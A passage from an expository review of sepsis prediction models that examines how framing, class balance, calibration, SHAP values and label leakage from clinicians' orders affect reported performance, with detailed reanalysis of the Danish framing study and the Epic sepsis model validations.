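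Supporters of using staff attention can point to a large trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System, which calculates an hourly risk score from the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% in the units that used the system and 0.95% in the others. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Wan and colleagues caution that training, the display and the way hospitals introduced the system may have contributed to these results.

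The trial is good evidence that nurses' attention contains useful information, but weaker evidence for prediction on clinical demand, because CONCERN uses attention as an input and runs every hour. A patient whom nurses rarely visit still gets a score, though it may be misleadingly low.

Signals that reflect clinicians' attention also depend on local routine. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict death in intensive care after removing some of the measurements. Removing the last 12 hours of data reduced performance more than removing the same number of measurements at random, and models that used observation patterns were more sensitive to these changes in timing. If a hospital changed its observation schedule, such a model's scores could change even if the patients were no different.

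### One prediction at a known event

A developer can also make one prediction at an event that happens to nearly every patient, such as arrival or the morning ward round. Lauritsen and colleagues call this an at-event framing. The timing of the prediction doesn't depend on whether anyone is worried about the patient, although the inputs may still depend on that.

Stewart, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *NPRL*, built such a model for injured patients in intensive care. At 6 a.m. each day, it uses data recorded since 10 p.m. to predict whether sepsis will begin within 24 hours. Staff get the result just before the morning round, when they plan the day's treatment, and can weigh it as they would a laboratory result. Stewart and colleagues also argue that night-time readings better reflect the patient's own physiology, because staff schedule most procedures during the day.

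If every patient on the invented ward had arrived at 6 a.m., this framing would give 1 positive and 60 negatives. Positives would make up 1.6% of the samples, close to the under 2% in Stewart and colleagues' data. As with any long prediction window, a correct alert might come 23 hours before onset or only one hour before. A patient who arrived at 8 a.m. and became septic that evening would never get a score.

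The largest recent example comes from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) used data from the first four hours of a child's emergency visit to predict sepsis within 48 hours of arrival, so the prediction window for a child who stays at least four hours is the next 44 hours. They trained the models on 1,604,422 visits and tested them on 719,298 later ones.

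The study excluded children who met the sepsis criteria during the first four hours, so a hospital still needs another way to detect them. The exclusion may also have missed children who were septic from the start but met the criteria only later, when staff tested them for organ dysfunction.

Alpern and colleagues also excluded trauma patients, whom they identified by diagnosis codes, and children who died in the emergency department or moved to a hospital outside the network. Staff may not know all of this at hour four, so a hospital would need to replace these exclusions with criteria it can check at that point, such as the reason for the visit.

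The better of the two models had an AUROC of 0.94, partly because it is easy to separate very sick children from the many with minor complaints, whom dynamic inclusion would have removed. Only 0.37% of the test visits led to sepsis, so taking one sample per visit doesn't make positives common when the developer includes every patient.

According to PECARN, the model's specificity was 80.7% at a sensitivity of 90%. Among 100,000 visits, it would catch 333 of the 370 children who develop sepsis and raise about 19,200 false alarms, so about one alert in 59 would be correct.

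Informative measurement can also affect this framing. The developers tried to avoid inputs that reflect clinicians' judgment, but oxygen saturation was an important predictor, and Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids* notes that a missing value may just mean the child was breathing comfortably. The models also used the triage category, which reflects a nurse's judgment, though they performed similarly without it.

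PECARN suggests using the predictions to decide which children need closer reassessment, and advises against letting the scores trigger treatment automatically. The study did not test the models in clinical use, and it is still unclear what clinicians should do for a child with a high score.

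## One Danish dataset in four framings

Published sepsis models differ in patients, inputs and definitions of sepsis as well as in framing, so comparing their AUROCs reveals little about the effect of framing. Lauritsen and colleagues removed most of those other differences by applying fixed time to onset, sliding windows, dynamic inclusion and prediction on clinical demand to a single set of Danish hospital records. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2021.

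### The experiment

The records came from Horsens Regional Hospital, a teaching hospital that serves 221,283 people in four municipalities. They cover 19,976 admissions of 13,134 people between September 2012 and December 2018. Of these admissions, 1,250 (6.25%) met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Most research on sepsis prediction uses intensive care data, but these patients were on general medical and surgical wards, where staff draw blood one to three times a day and measure vital signs one to eight times.

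The inputs came from 19 blood tests and 6 vital signs measured in the 12 hours before the prediction time. Lauritsen and colleagues split those 12 hours in half and calculated how much each measurement changed from the first half to the second, which made 50 inputs in all. For the fixed-time framing, they took each septic patient's data sample 12 hours before onset and gave each control a random onset time. The other three framings used a 12-hour prediction window, and the two with sliding windows moved them 6 hours at a time.

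They trained five algorithms under each framing. Logistic regression gives every input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs. The other four combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the pulse above 110?" Random forest and extra trees build their trees independently and average their predictions. XGBoost and LightGBM build them one after another, with each new tree correcting the earlier trees' errors.

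The researchers repeated the training five times, each time testing on a different tenth of the data, and never split one patient's data between training and testing. With four framings and five algorithms, they trained 100 models in total. Each test set had about 2,000 admissions, of which about 125 were septic.

### Four class balances

The table gives the best result for each framing. The last two columns show the AUPRC and the highest possible AUPRC, each divided by the share of positives, which is roughly the AUPRC of random guessing.

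| Framing | Positives to negatives | Best AUROC | Best AUPRC | AUPRC relative to guessing | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time to onset | 1 to 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 7 times | 16 times |
| Sliding window | 1 to 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 5 times | 751 times |
| Dynamic inclusion | 1 to 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 5 times | 484 times |
| On clinical demand | 1 to 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 47 times | 245 times |

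The fixed-time framing has the highest AUROC, and its AUPRC is 67 times that of the sliding window. Much of the difference in AUPRC comes from class balance. If π is the share of positives, then

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

For the earlier alarm, which fires for 60% of positives and 5% of negatives, PPV is 44% with 1 positive to 15 negatives, 4.7% at 1 to 244, 2.4% at 1 to 483 and 1.6% at 1 to 750. The AUPRC averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity, so it too falls as positives become rarer.

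The AUROC doesn't change, but *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that the ROC curve conveys little about predictive values. A hospital could choose a model with an AUROC of 0.90 and still find that nearly all of the model's alerts are false.

A rough calculation separates the effect of class balance from the effect of worse ranking. If a model's scores for positives and negatives form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.906 would give an AUPRC of about 0.52 at 1 positive to 15 negatives, not far from the 0.466 that Lauritsen and colleagues measured. At 1 to 750, the same curves would give about 0.06. Lowering the AUROC to 0.756 reduces the AUPRC further, to about 0.006, close to the measured 0.007. Class balance therefore accounts for a roughly ninefold drop, and worse ranking for most of the rest.

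Lauritsen and colleagues recommend the AUPRC partly because it ignores true negatives, and argue that a large number of them won't affect it. This holds for extra negatives that never trigger an alarm, but a random batch will include some that do, which is why the AUPRC fell so far in their results. They also say the AUPRC focuses on the positive examples, a common claim that *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) calls unfounded. The AUROC and AUPRC both average over the model's false positive rate, but the AUPRC gives more weight to the samples with the highest scores, whether they are positive or negative.

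### Which framing has the best AUPRC?

Dividing an AUPRC by the share of positives is a common way to compare results across class balances. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* also does this and calls the result a "lifted" AUPRC. On this measure, prediction on clinical demand scores far higher than the other framings, at 47 times the score for random guessing, and the fixed-time framing is only slightly better than the two sliding ones.

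But the highest possible ratio to guessing also differs between framings. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1, which is 16 times the score for guessing at 1 to 15, so no fixed-time model could have reached 47. An alternative is to measure how far each model gets from guessing towards a perfect score. The fixed-time framing then leads with 43%, followed by clinical demand with 19%, and the two sliding framings get less than 1%. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rank different framings first, so a ranking by AUPRC depends on an arbitrary choice.

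The result for clinical demand is also odd. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.742, which under the bell-curve assumption would give an AUPRC of about 0.015 at a ratio of 1 positive to 244 negatives. The measured AUPRC was 0.192, more than ten times as high, so the model must have ranked some of the positives extremely well. A model that ranked one in six positives above every negative, and was mediocre at ranking the rest, would produce similar numbers.

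Those positives may come from a few patients whom staff watched closely. If nurses assessed a patient ten times in the 12 hours before onset, a model that detected the decline would make ten correct predictions for a single case.

An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of the Framing of Machine Learning Risk Prediction Models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021), reported a much lower score on the same 19,976 admissions. It used only XGBoost, which had an AUPRC of 0.014 for clinical demand, or 3.5 times the score for guessing. In the published article, XGBoost's AUPRC for the same framing was 0.114, or 28 times the score for guessing. The confidence intervals are far apart, and the published article doesn't discuss the change. The algorithm's settings may have changed between versions, but an eightfold difference makes the 47-fold result harder to rely on.

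Precision at the top of the ranking is difficult to measure. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that the precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and the classes are very imbalanced. With about 125 septic admissions in each test set, a few patients can change the AUPRC considerably.

### Correcting predicted risks

A model trained at 1 to 15 gives risks that are far too high for a ward where the ratio is 1 to 750. If class balance is the only difference, a developer can correct them by converting each risk p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplying:

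corrected odds = predicted odds × (negatives per positive in training / negatives per positive in use)

A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 15/750 gives 0.0086, which is a risk of about 0.85%. A predicted risk of 90% becomes about 15%.

This correction undoes the effect of *resampling*, in which a developer changes the class balance of the training data. For example, randomly deleting 98% of the sliding window's negatives would change its ratio from one positive per 750 negatives to one per 15. An algorithm may learn better from the more balanced data, but the resulting model will overstate everyone's risk. Copying the positives fifty times, or giving each one fifty times the weight in training, has much the same effect on the predicted risks and adds no information about septic patients.

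The fixed-time framing also has a ratio of 1 to 15, but that ratio comes from taking one sample per stay, not from randomly deleting 98% of the sliding window's negatives. The positives are also taken exactly 12 hours before onset instead of at various times within the last 12 hours. Both changes affect P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class. The corrected risk of 0.85% would be right only if that distribution were the same in both framings, for positives and for negatives.

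The negatives differed between the fixed-time and sliding-window framings. According to the supplement to the study's earlier version, heart rate was missing from 25% of the fixed-time samples and 37% of the sliding-window samples. Negatives make up at least 94% of the samples in both framings, so differences among the positives can't explain this gap. A likely reason is that long stays dominate the sliding-window samples, and staff probably measure long-stay patients less often once they are stable. Multiplying the odds can't correct for this, so the developer would have to retrain the model on samples that resemble the ones it will be used on.

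### Calibration scores

Lauritsen and colleagues also compared calibration, partly with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. If a model gives a positive sample a risk of 10%, the squared error is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. They calculated the score separately for positives and negatives and multiplied it by 100.

The best Brier scores for positive samples were 66 with fixed time to onset, 87 on clinical demand and 97 with each kind of sliding window. Most of this pattern follows from class balance. A model that gave every sample the average risk would score 88 on positives when the ratio of positives to negatives is 1 to 15, 99 at 1 to 244 and nearly 100 at 1 to 750. When the average risk is 0.13%, a prediction of 5% is very high, but it still scores 90 on a positive sample.

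They measured calibration mainly by the average calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions by predicted risk, found the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group, and averaged the gaps. The lowest error in each framing was 39% for fixed-time, 42% for clinical demand, 65% for dynamic inclusion and 67% for the sliding window.

Every band counts equally in these figures, however few samples it contains, so they don't mean that a typical prediction was wrong by 39 or 67 percentage points. Suppose a sliding-window model gives 300,000 samples a risk below 10%, nearly all correctly, and gives three samples a risk of 95%. If all three are negative, their band has an error of 95 points and counts as much as the 300,000 samples. The measure therefore mostly reflects the rare high predictions. That may suit an alert system, because high predictions trigger the alerts, but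 the estimates rest on very few samples.

Lauritsen and colleagues use the fixed-time model to argue that a model can have strong discrimination and calibration and still be of little clinical use. The fixed-time model had the lowest average calibration error of the four, but an error of 39% isn't strong calibration. The argument about clinical use doesn't depend on these numbers, because it is based on the unknown onset time.

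### How SHAP values work

Lauritsen and colleagues calculated *SHAP values* to find out which signals the models had learned. A SHAP value is one input's contribution to one prediction. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here, the players are the inputs and the payout is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

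Suppose a model uses only pulse and temperature, and its average prediction is 6%. For one patient, it would predict 10% from the pulse alone, 12% from the temperature alone and 20% from both. Adding the pulse first raises the prediction by 4 points (from 6% to 10%), while adding it after the temperature raises it by 8 (from 12% to 20%). The pulse's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 6 points. The same calculation gives temperature 8 points. The two SHAP values add up to 14 points, the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this patient.

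With 50 inputs, the method averages over every possible order, and programs for decision trees have shortcuts for this. Researchers can then rank the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, or plot one input's SHAP values against its measurements. An upward slope means the model gives patients with higher readings a higher risk. SHAP values describe the model, not the disease, so an input can have large values because it reflects how the developer chose the samples.

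### The oxygen finding

One input was oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's hemoglobin carrying oxygen, which is measured with a clip on the finger. Low saturation is a warning sign and adds points to early warning scores.

The models treated oxygen saturation similarly under three of the framings, but under fixed time to onset, the model associated higher saturation with a higher risk of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues call this "of course, wrong" and suggest that biases in the framing might be responsible, but they did not test the cause.

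Oxygen treatment is one possible cause. The model's inputs did not include whether a patient was receiving extra oxygen. A very ill patient on oxygen may have a saturation of 99%, while a recovering patient breathing ordinary air has 95%. If many septic patients' samples came from early in the stay, when patients were more likely to be on oxygen, and the controls' random times came later, high saturation would distinguish septic patients from controls. Under a sliding window, the negatives also include the controls' early hours, so this difference would be smaller. A developer could test this explanation by giving the controls onset times from septic patients and retraining the model. If the association disappeared, the random times probably caused it.

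Chance is another possibility. Lauritsen and colleagues pooled the SHAP values from five rounds of training, but any two of the training sets shared three quarters of their data, so an accidental pattern could easily appear in all five.

The association may even accurately describe the fixed-time samples. The model would then have learned its training data correctly, and the harm would come from using it on a ward where the samples look different. Correcting for class balance would not help, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. Of two otherwise identical patients, the one with better oxygen saturation would still get the higher predicted risk.

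The SHAP analysis used XGBoost, whose published AUROC was 0.777 for fixed time to onset and 0.779 for clinical demand. The two models ranked their own test samples about equally well but used oxygen saturation in opposite ways. This may be the study's most useful result, because a developer who checked only the AUROC would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The clinical-demand model relied most on breathing rate and, as a doctor would expect, assigned a higher risk to patients who were breathing fast. Lauritsen and colleagues also report that it learned more from changes over time than the other models did. This fits its training data, since far fewer of its samples lacked these changes.

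### The choice of algorithm

The fixed-time framing's lead in AUROC depends heavily on the algorithm. The table gives the average AUROC for all twenty combinations.

| Algorithm | Fixed time to onset | Sliding window | Dynamic inclusion | On clinical demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.774 |
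| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.735 |

With extra trees, the AUROC was 0.34 higher under fixed time to onset than with a sliding window. With XGBoost, it was only 0.02 higher, and the confidence intervals overlap. In this comparison, how much the framing appears to affect the AUROC depends heavily on the choice of model.

The ranking of the algorithms also nearly reverses. Extra trees was the best of the five under fixed time to onset and the worst with a sliding window. A developer who chose it from the fixed-time results and retrained it for a sliding window would have had a model only slightly better than guessing.

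The rarity of positives may partly explain the low AUROCs. Extra trees and random forests often grow each tree until every final group contains only positives or only negatives. With one positive in 751 samples, nearly all of those groups are negative, and many patients therefore get a score of zero from every tree. The AUROC counts a tie between a positive and a negative as half a success, the same as guessing. If this happened, the low AUROCs partly reflect how these algorithms handle imbalance, and different settings might have raised them considerably.

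The earlier version of the study supports this reading. In it, Lauritsen and colleagues reported XGBoost AUROCs of 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.76, in the order of the table's columns, and described them as similar. Whatever changed between that version and the published article lowered the fixed-time AUROC from 0.82 to 0.777, a drop twice as large as the published gap between fixed time to onset and the sliding window.

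### Where did the 1 to 750 come from?

A ratio of 1 positive to 750 negatives is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the study. With a 12-hour prediction window and a 6-hour shift, each septic stay can supply two positive samples. If all 1,250 septic stays did so, there would be 2,500 positives and, at that ratio, 1,875,000 negatives. That is about 94 negatives for each of the 19,976 admissions, which would take more than 23 days to collect at one every six hours. Average stays on general wards are rarely that long.

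Suppose instead that the average stay was five days, as on the invented ward, so that each of the 18,726 stays without sepsis supplied 17 negatives. A ratio of 1 positive to 750 negatives would then mean about 424 positives. At two positives per septic stay, these would come from only 212 stays, and about five in six septic stays would have supplied none.

This could happen if most patients became septic soon after arrival, before the model had a full observation window. *UnfoldML* (2022) found an extreme case in intensive care data from Boston, where 88.1% of the patients with sepsis had onset within six hours of admission to the unit. Excluding early onsets and very short stays left 2,370 of the 20,009 septic patients.

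Early onset would be a problem for the fixed-time framing, though. Its ratio of 1 to 15 matches that of septic stays to other stays (1,250 to 18,726), so every septic stay appears to have supplied a sample. For a patient who became septic within 12 hours of admission, the prediction time would fall before the stay began, so the sample would contain little or no data. If many training samples were like this, a model could identify septic patients by the gaps in their records, which would raise the fixed-time AUROC for reasons unrelated to illness.

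Samples taken after onset might also help explain the lower AUROCs under the other three framings. Lauritsen and colleagues divided the entire admission into samples and labeled each one negative unless onset fell within its prediction window. They don't mention stopping at onset. If they kept sampling after it, a patient who had been septic for two hours would be labeled negative, which would add negatives and train the model to rate obvious sepsis as low risk.

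The supplement to the earlier version describes the patients' age, illnesses and medicines in detail. But it leaves out the figures that would show whether the fixed-time result depends on nearly empty samples, namely the patients' lengths of stay, their onset times and the number of samples under each framing.

### Other weaknesses

In the published article, the table showing how often each vital sign was missing appears to contain a copying error. The columns for fixed time to onset and the sliding window are identical in all twelve rows, to two decimal places, which would almost never happen with samples taken at such different times. The earlier version's supplement has the same sliding-window figures but lower fixed-time figures, for example 24.97% instead of 36.61% for heart rate. The supplement's figures are probably correct. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

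The models had little laboratory data. According to the supplement, creatinine was missing from 61% to 72% of samples, depending on the framing, and bilirubin and platelets were each missing from at least 90%. These tests are used to grade three of the six organ systems in the SOFA score. The models therefore had less opportunity than most intensive care models to reproduce the SOFA formula from its inputs, but the study's onset times also depend on these tests, which staff ordered only occasionally.

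Lauritsen and colleagues filled some gaps by copying values forwards and backwards in time. Backward filling is harmless if it stays within the observation window. If they filled each patient's whole record before cutting it into samples, a sample could contain a result from after its prediction time, which would be a temporal leak. From their description, they seem to have cut the samples first, but they don't state where the filling stopped.

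Even filling in missing values within the window can mislead a model. If a patient has one heart rate reading in 12 hours, copying it into the other half of the window makes the change in heart rate zero. In the sliding-window data, about 44% of samples had a heart rate reading in only one half. Filling across the window would have made heart rate look steady in all these patients, even though nobody had measured whether it changed.

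The study also excluded admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, which Lauritsen and colleagues acknowledge a hospital couldn't do in live use. *From compute to care*, a study of a system that predicts deterioration on general wards, excluded very short and very long stays from the data used to build the model, but kept them in the test data so that the results would reflect real use.

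The main limitation is that Lauritsen and colleagues tested each model only on samples from its own framing. The fixed-time model's AUROC of 0.906 could reflect a better model, an easier test, or both. They could have separated these explanations, as Yuan and Sherman did for other outcomes, by running all four models on one sliding-window test set. Without that step, their results show that framing changes the scores and the learned signals, but not which framing produces the best model for a ward.

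### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another hospital's records. Anyone repeating it on the Danish data would need permission to use the data and would have to rewrite part of the software. Lauritsen and colleagues published their analysis code, but the data extraction code relies on proprietary libraries from Enversion, a company that employed three of them.

The closest later test is the Berlin study, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, which cites the Danish finding that fixed time to onset had the highest AUROC. Its own fixed-time test gave a slightly higher AUROC than hourly scoring on the Boston data, but not on the Berlin data. The study used the same trained models throughout, so its results concern how framing changes the test and don't address the Danish study's other question, how framing changes what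 a model learns.

Other researchers have adopted the Danish study's vocabulary. Stewart and colleagues cite the study on the consequences of framing. They chose a sliding window for their nightly sepsis predictions but did not compare it with other framings.

Outside sepsis, de Carvalho, Alexim and colleagues (2023), in *The framing of time-dependent machine learning models improves risk estimation*, studied 6,341 Brazilian patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. They built separate rules for patients aged 55 or under and for short-term and long-term outcomes. Among the younger patients, the separate rules detected 80% of later deaths and heart problems, compared with 69% for a rule designed for patients of all ages. Because the comparison changes the group of patients as well as the time windows, the improvement can't all be attributed to framing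 in the Danish sense.

One part of their study isolates timing a little better. For long-term predictions, they compared a model that used data from the first 48 hours in hospital with one that used the whole stay and predicted events after discharge. With a neural network called DeepHit, the whole-stay version ranked patients better (0.722 against 0.681 on a scale similar to the AUROC). With the other three methods, the difference was at most 0.011. The two versions also predicted different sets of events. As in the Danish data, the apparent effect of the framing depended on the algorithm.

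## How clinicians' suspicion enters the model

The Danish models used only vital signs and blood results. Many other sepsis models also use records of what staff did, such as which drugs a doctor ordered. If the doctor already suspects sepsis, those records reflect that suspicion, and a model can get a high AUROC by reproducing it.

### From an order to a positive sample

Suppose events on the invented ward happen in a different order. At hour 34, a doctor notices that the septic patient looks grey and clammy. The doctor orders antibiotics, a blood culture and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The patient has one SOFA point at this time. The laboratory result that adds the second arrives at hour 40, so onset is still hour 40 under the "later of the two" rule.

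With a 12-hour prediction window and one prediction an hour, this patient provides 12 positive samples, at hours 28 to 39. The six from hour 34 onwards contain the doctor's orders. Any framing that samples right up to onset will include such orders whenever staff act before the record meets the formal definition of sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this *label leakage*. It differs from a temporal leak. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a temporal leak in which models predict events during a hospital stay from billing codes that coders finalize only after discharge. A developer can catch such codes by checking when each entry became visible. The orders at hour 34 pass that check, as Yang and colleagues point out, because they were already in the record when the model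 made its later predictions.

### Why training rewards the signal

Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, using any input that helps. A clinician's order can help a great deal because it reflects information missing from the data tables, such as the patient's color or what a relative told the nurse. An antibiotic order is also a very simple input, and Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks favored simple inputs and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better.

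Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much an order can reveal. Let b₁ be the share of patients with sepsis ahead of them who worry the doctor, and b₀ the share of other patients who do. Let q₁ be the chance that the doctor orders a test for a worrying patient, and q₀ the chance for any other patient. Then

P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose doctors worry about 80% of the patients who will become septic and 5% of the others, and order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they worry about and 10% of the rest. Then 74% of the future septic patients have an order, compared with 14% of the others, so an order multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 5.3. If the hospital tested everyone on arrival, having an order would not help predict sepsis.

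The formula assumes that the order is related to sepsis only through the doctor's worry and the model's other inputs. If so, the order adds no information about sepsis for someone who has those inputs and knows that the doctor is worried. The doctor who placed the order already knows both, and so learns little from an alert that depends on the order.

Measuring warning time from sepsis onset hides the fact that an alert may come after clinicians have already acted. Suppose a doctor starts treatment at hour 34, the model raises an alert at hour 35, and onset is recorded at hour 40. A developer can report five hours' warning, even though the alert came an hour after treatment started. Yang and colleagues show that a model can make perfect predictions with long warning times even if every alert comes after staff have recognized the illness.

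### When nobody orders a test

A missing test order can also mislead a model. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, studied emergency patients in Massachusetts. In their training data, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A model trained on such data could learn that an untested patient almost certainly doesn't have sepsis.

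Prasad and colleagues point to an earlier emergency department model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this improved performance. A low lactate result is reassuring, so Prasad and colleagues argue that giving untested patients this value comes close to assuming they don't have sepsis.

A doctor who sees the low score may put off the test, which keeps the score low. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock" and warn that such a model could be worse than having no model. They present it as a theoretical risk and did not measure how often it happens.

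### The first version of Epic's model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used clinicians' actions in both its inputs, which included antibiotics, and its target. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model there, objected that clinicians miss sepsis, so a model built this way learns only from the cases they recognized.

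*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays at five hospitals in Colorado. Epic's model identified septic patients better than the early warning score already in use there (AUROC 0.73 against 0.62), but it reached its alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn the first lactate sample. The model did not run in the emergency departments, and the typical patient got a first score 7 hours after admission, which probably explains part of the delay.

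The best-known test of Epic's sepsis model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 67% of the septic patients. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

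Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from leakage. The university's article says the researchers removed scores from after clinicians had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital, say the study used scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. Their own AUROC for that period was 0.62, almost identical to the 2021 study's 0.63, so the 2021 result probably still includes many scores from after treatment began.

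### Removing the scores that came after treatment

Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model performed without those later scores. They used 77,582 adult hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis, defined by a combination of CDC and CMS criteria, occurred in 3,766 of them. They took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that staff had recognized sepsis.

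In 84.8% of septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, but the gap was often short. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before, though a quarter came more than 11 hours before. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of septic stays.

The model gave a score every 20 minutes. For each stay, the researchers kept the highest score up to a cut-off time and used these scores to calculate the AUROC. They also counted a stay as flagged if its highest score was 6 or more, the hospital's alert threshold.

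| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Of the patients flagged before staff had ordered anything, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients. The AUROC was 0.53 with scores from before staff ordered a blood culture and 0.61 with scores from before they ordered fluids. Doctors may order cultures mainly when they strongly suspect an infection, which would explain why the cut-off at the culture lowered the AUROC more.

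Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent ability came from predictions made after clinicians had recognized sepsis. Their colleague Jenna Wiens suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

### How much of the drop is leakage?

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record before the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. When Kamran and colleagues grouped septic patients by the number of orders available, the model still did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

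They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If having less and earlier data hurt both models equally, leakage through orders would account for about 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model, or two fifths. This is a rough estimate, partly because nursing scores can reflect a nurse's concern, so the comparison model may have some leakage too. Yang and colleagues add that moving the cut-off changes which patients and hours remain, so the change in AUROC can't directly measure the contribution of clinicians' judgment.

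Taking the highest score per stay is also a problem because longer stays have more chances to produce a high score. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for 258. Kamran and colleagues don't clearly state whether they also stopped counting scores after a treatment order for patients without sepsis, and they list order times only for septic patients.

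Even if a model's scores were random, a stay with more scores would be more likely to have the highest one. If one stay has n independent random scores and another has m, the chance that the highest comes from the first is n / (n + m). With 15 scores against 258, the model's AUROC would be 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real scores change slowly from one to the next, so the true effect must be much smaller. But it could easily push an AUROC below 0.5, where Kamran and colleagues' entire confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.48 lies. Epic's model may therefore have had some ability before treatment that this comparison hid.

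In the first row of the table, the bias is in the opposite direction. Septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours, so when all scores up to discharge were included, they had about three times as many chances of a high score as the others. Random numbers would get an AUROC of about 0.76. The fall from 0.87 to 0.47 therefore combines leakage, recognition of patients who already had sepsis, sparser data and a change in which group had more scores. The same change in stay lengths between the last two cut-offs presumably affected the comparison model, so the 0.06 is a better guide to leakage than the whole fall.

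The sensitivity and PPV before treatment are harder to dismiss. A ward receives false alarms throughout a patient's stay, so counting them all is realistic. At this hospital and threshold, the model flagged one in five septic patients before staff had ordered anything.

### Epic's response and the evidence from use

After the study appeared, a spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had tested the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. According to Epic, these organizations found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

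MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial of sepsis warnings in its emergency department. Patients whose care team could see the warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The warnings also went to pharmacists.

These results don't contradict the Michigan study, because they measure different things. An alert that follows a lactate order can still come before the antibiotics and prompt someone to give them. Later alerts can therefore be useful even if the model has a poor AUROC before the first order, and a trial that finds faster treatment doesn't show that the model recognized sepsis before the staff did. The evidence on treatment times is also mixed, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the same model that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

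### Changing the inputs, the window or the target

A developer who wants warnings before anyone suspects sepsis can change the training data in several ways. The table shows three of them for the invented patient, with hourly predictions and a 12-hour prediction window.

| Training data | Positive samples (hour) | Positives with orders in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, onset at hour 40 | 28 to 39 | 6 of 12 |
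| Orders removed from the inputs | 28 to 39 | None |
| Every stay ends at the first order | 28 to 33 | None |
| Onset moved to the first order | 22 to 33 | None |

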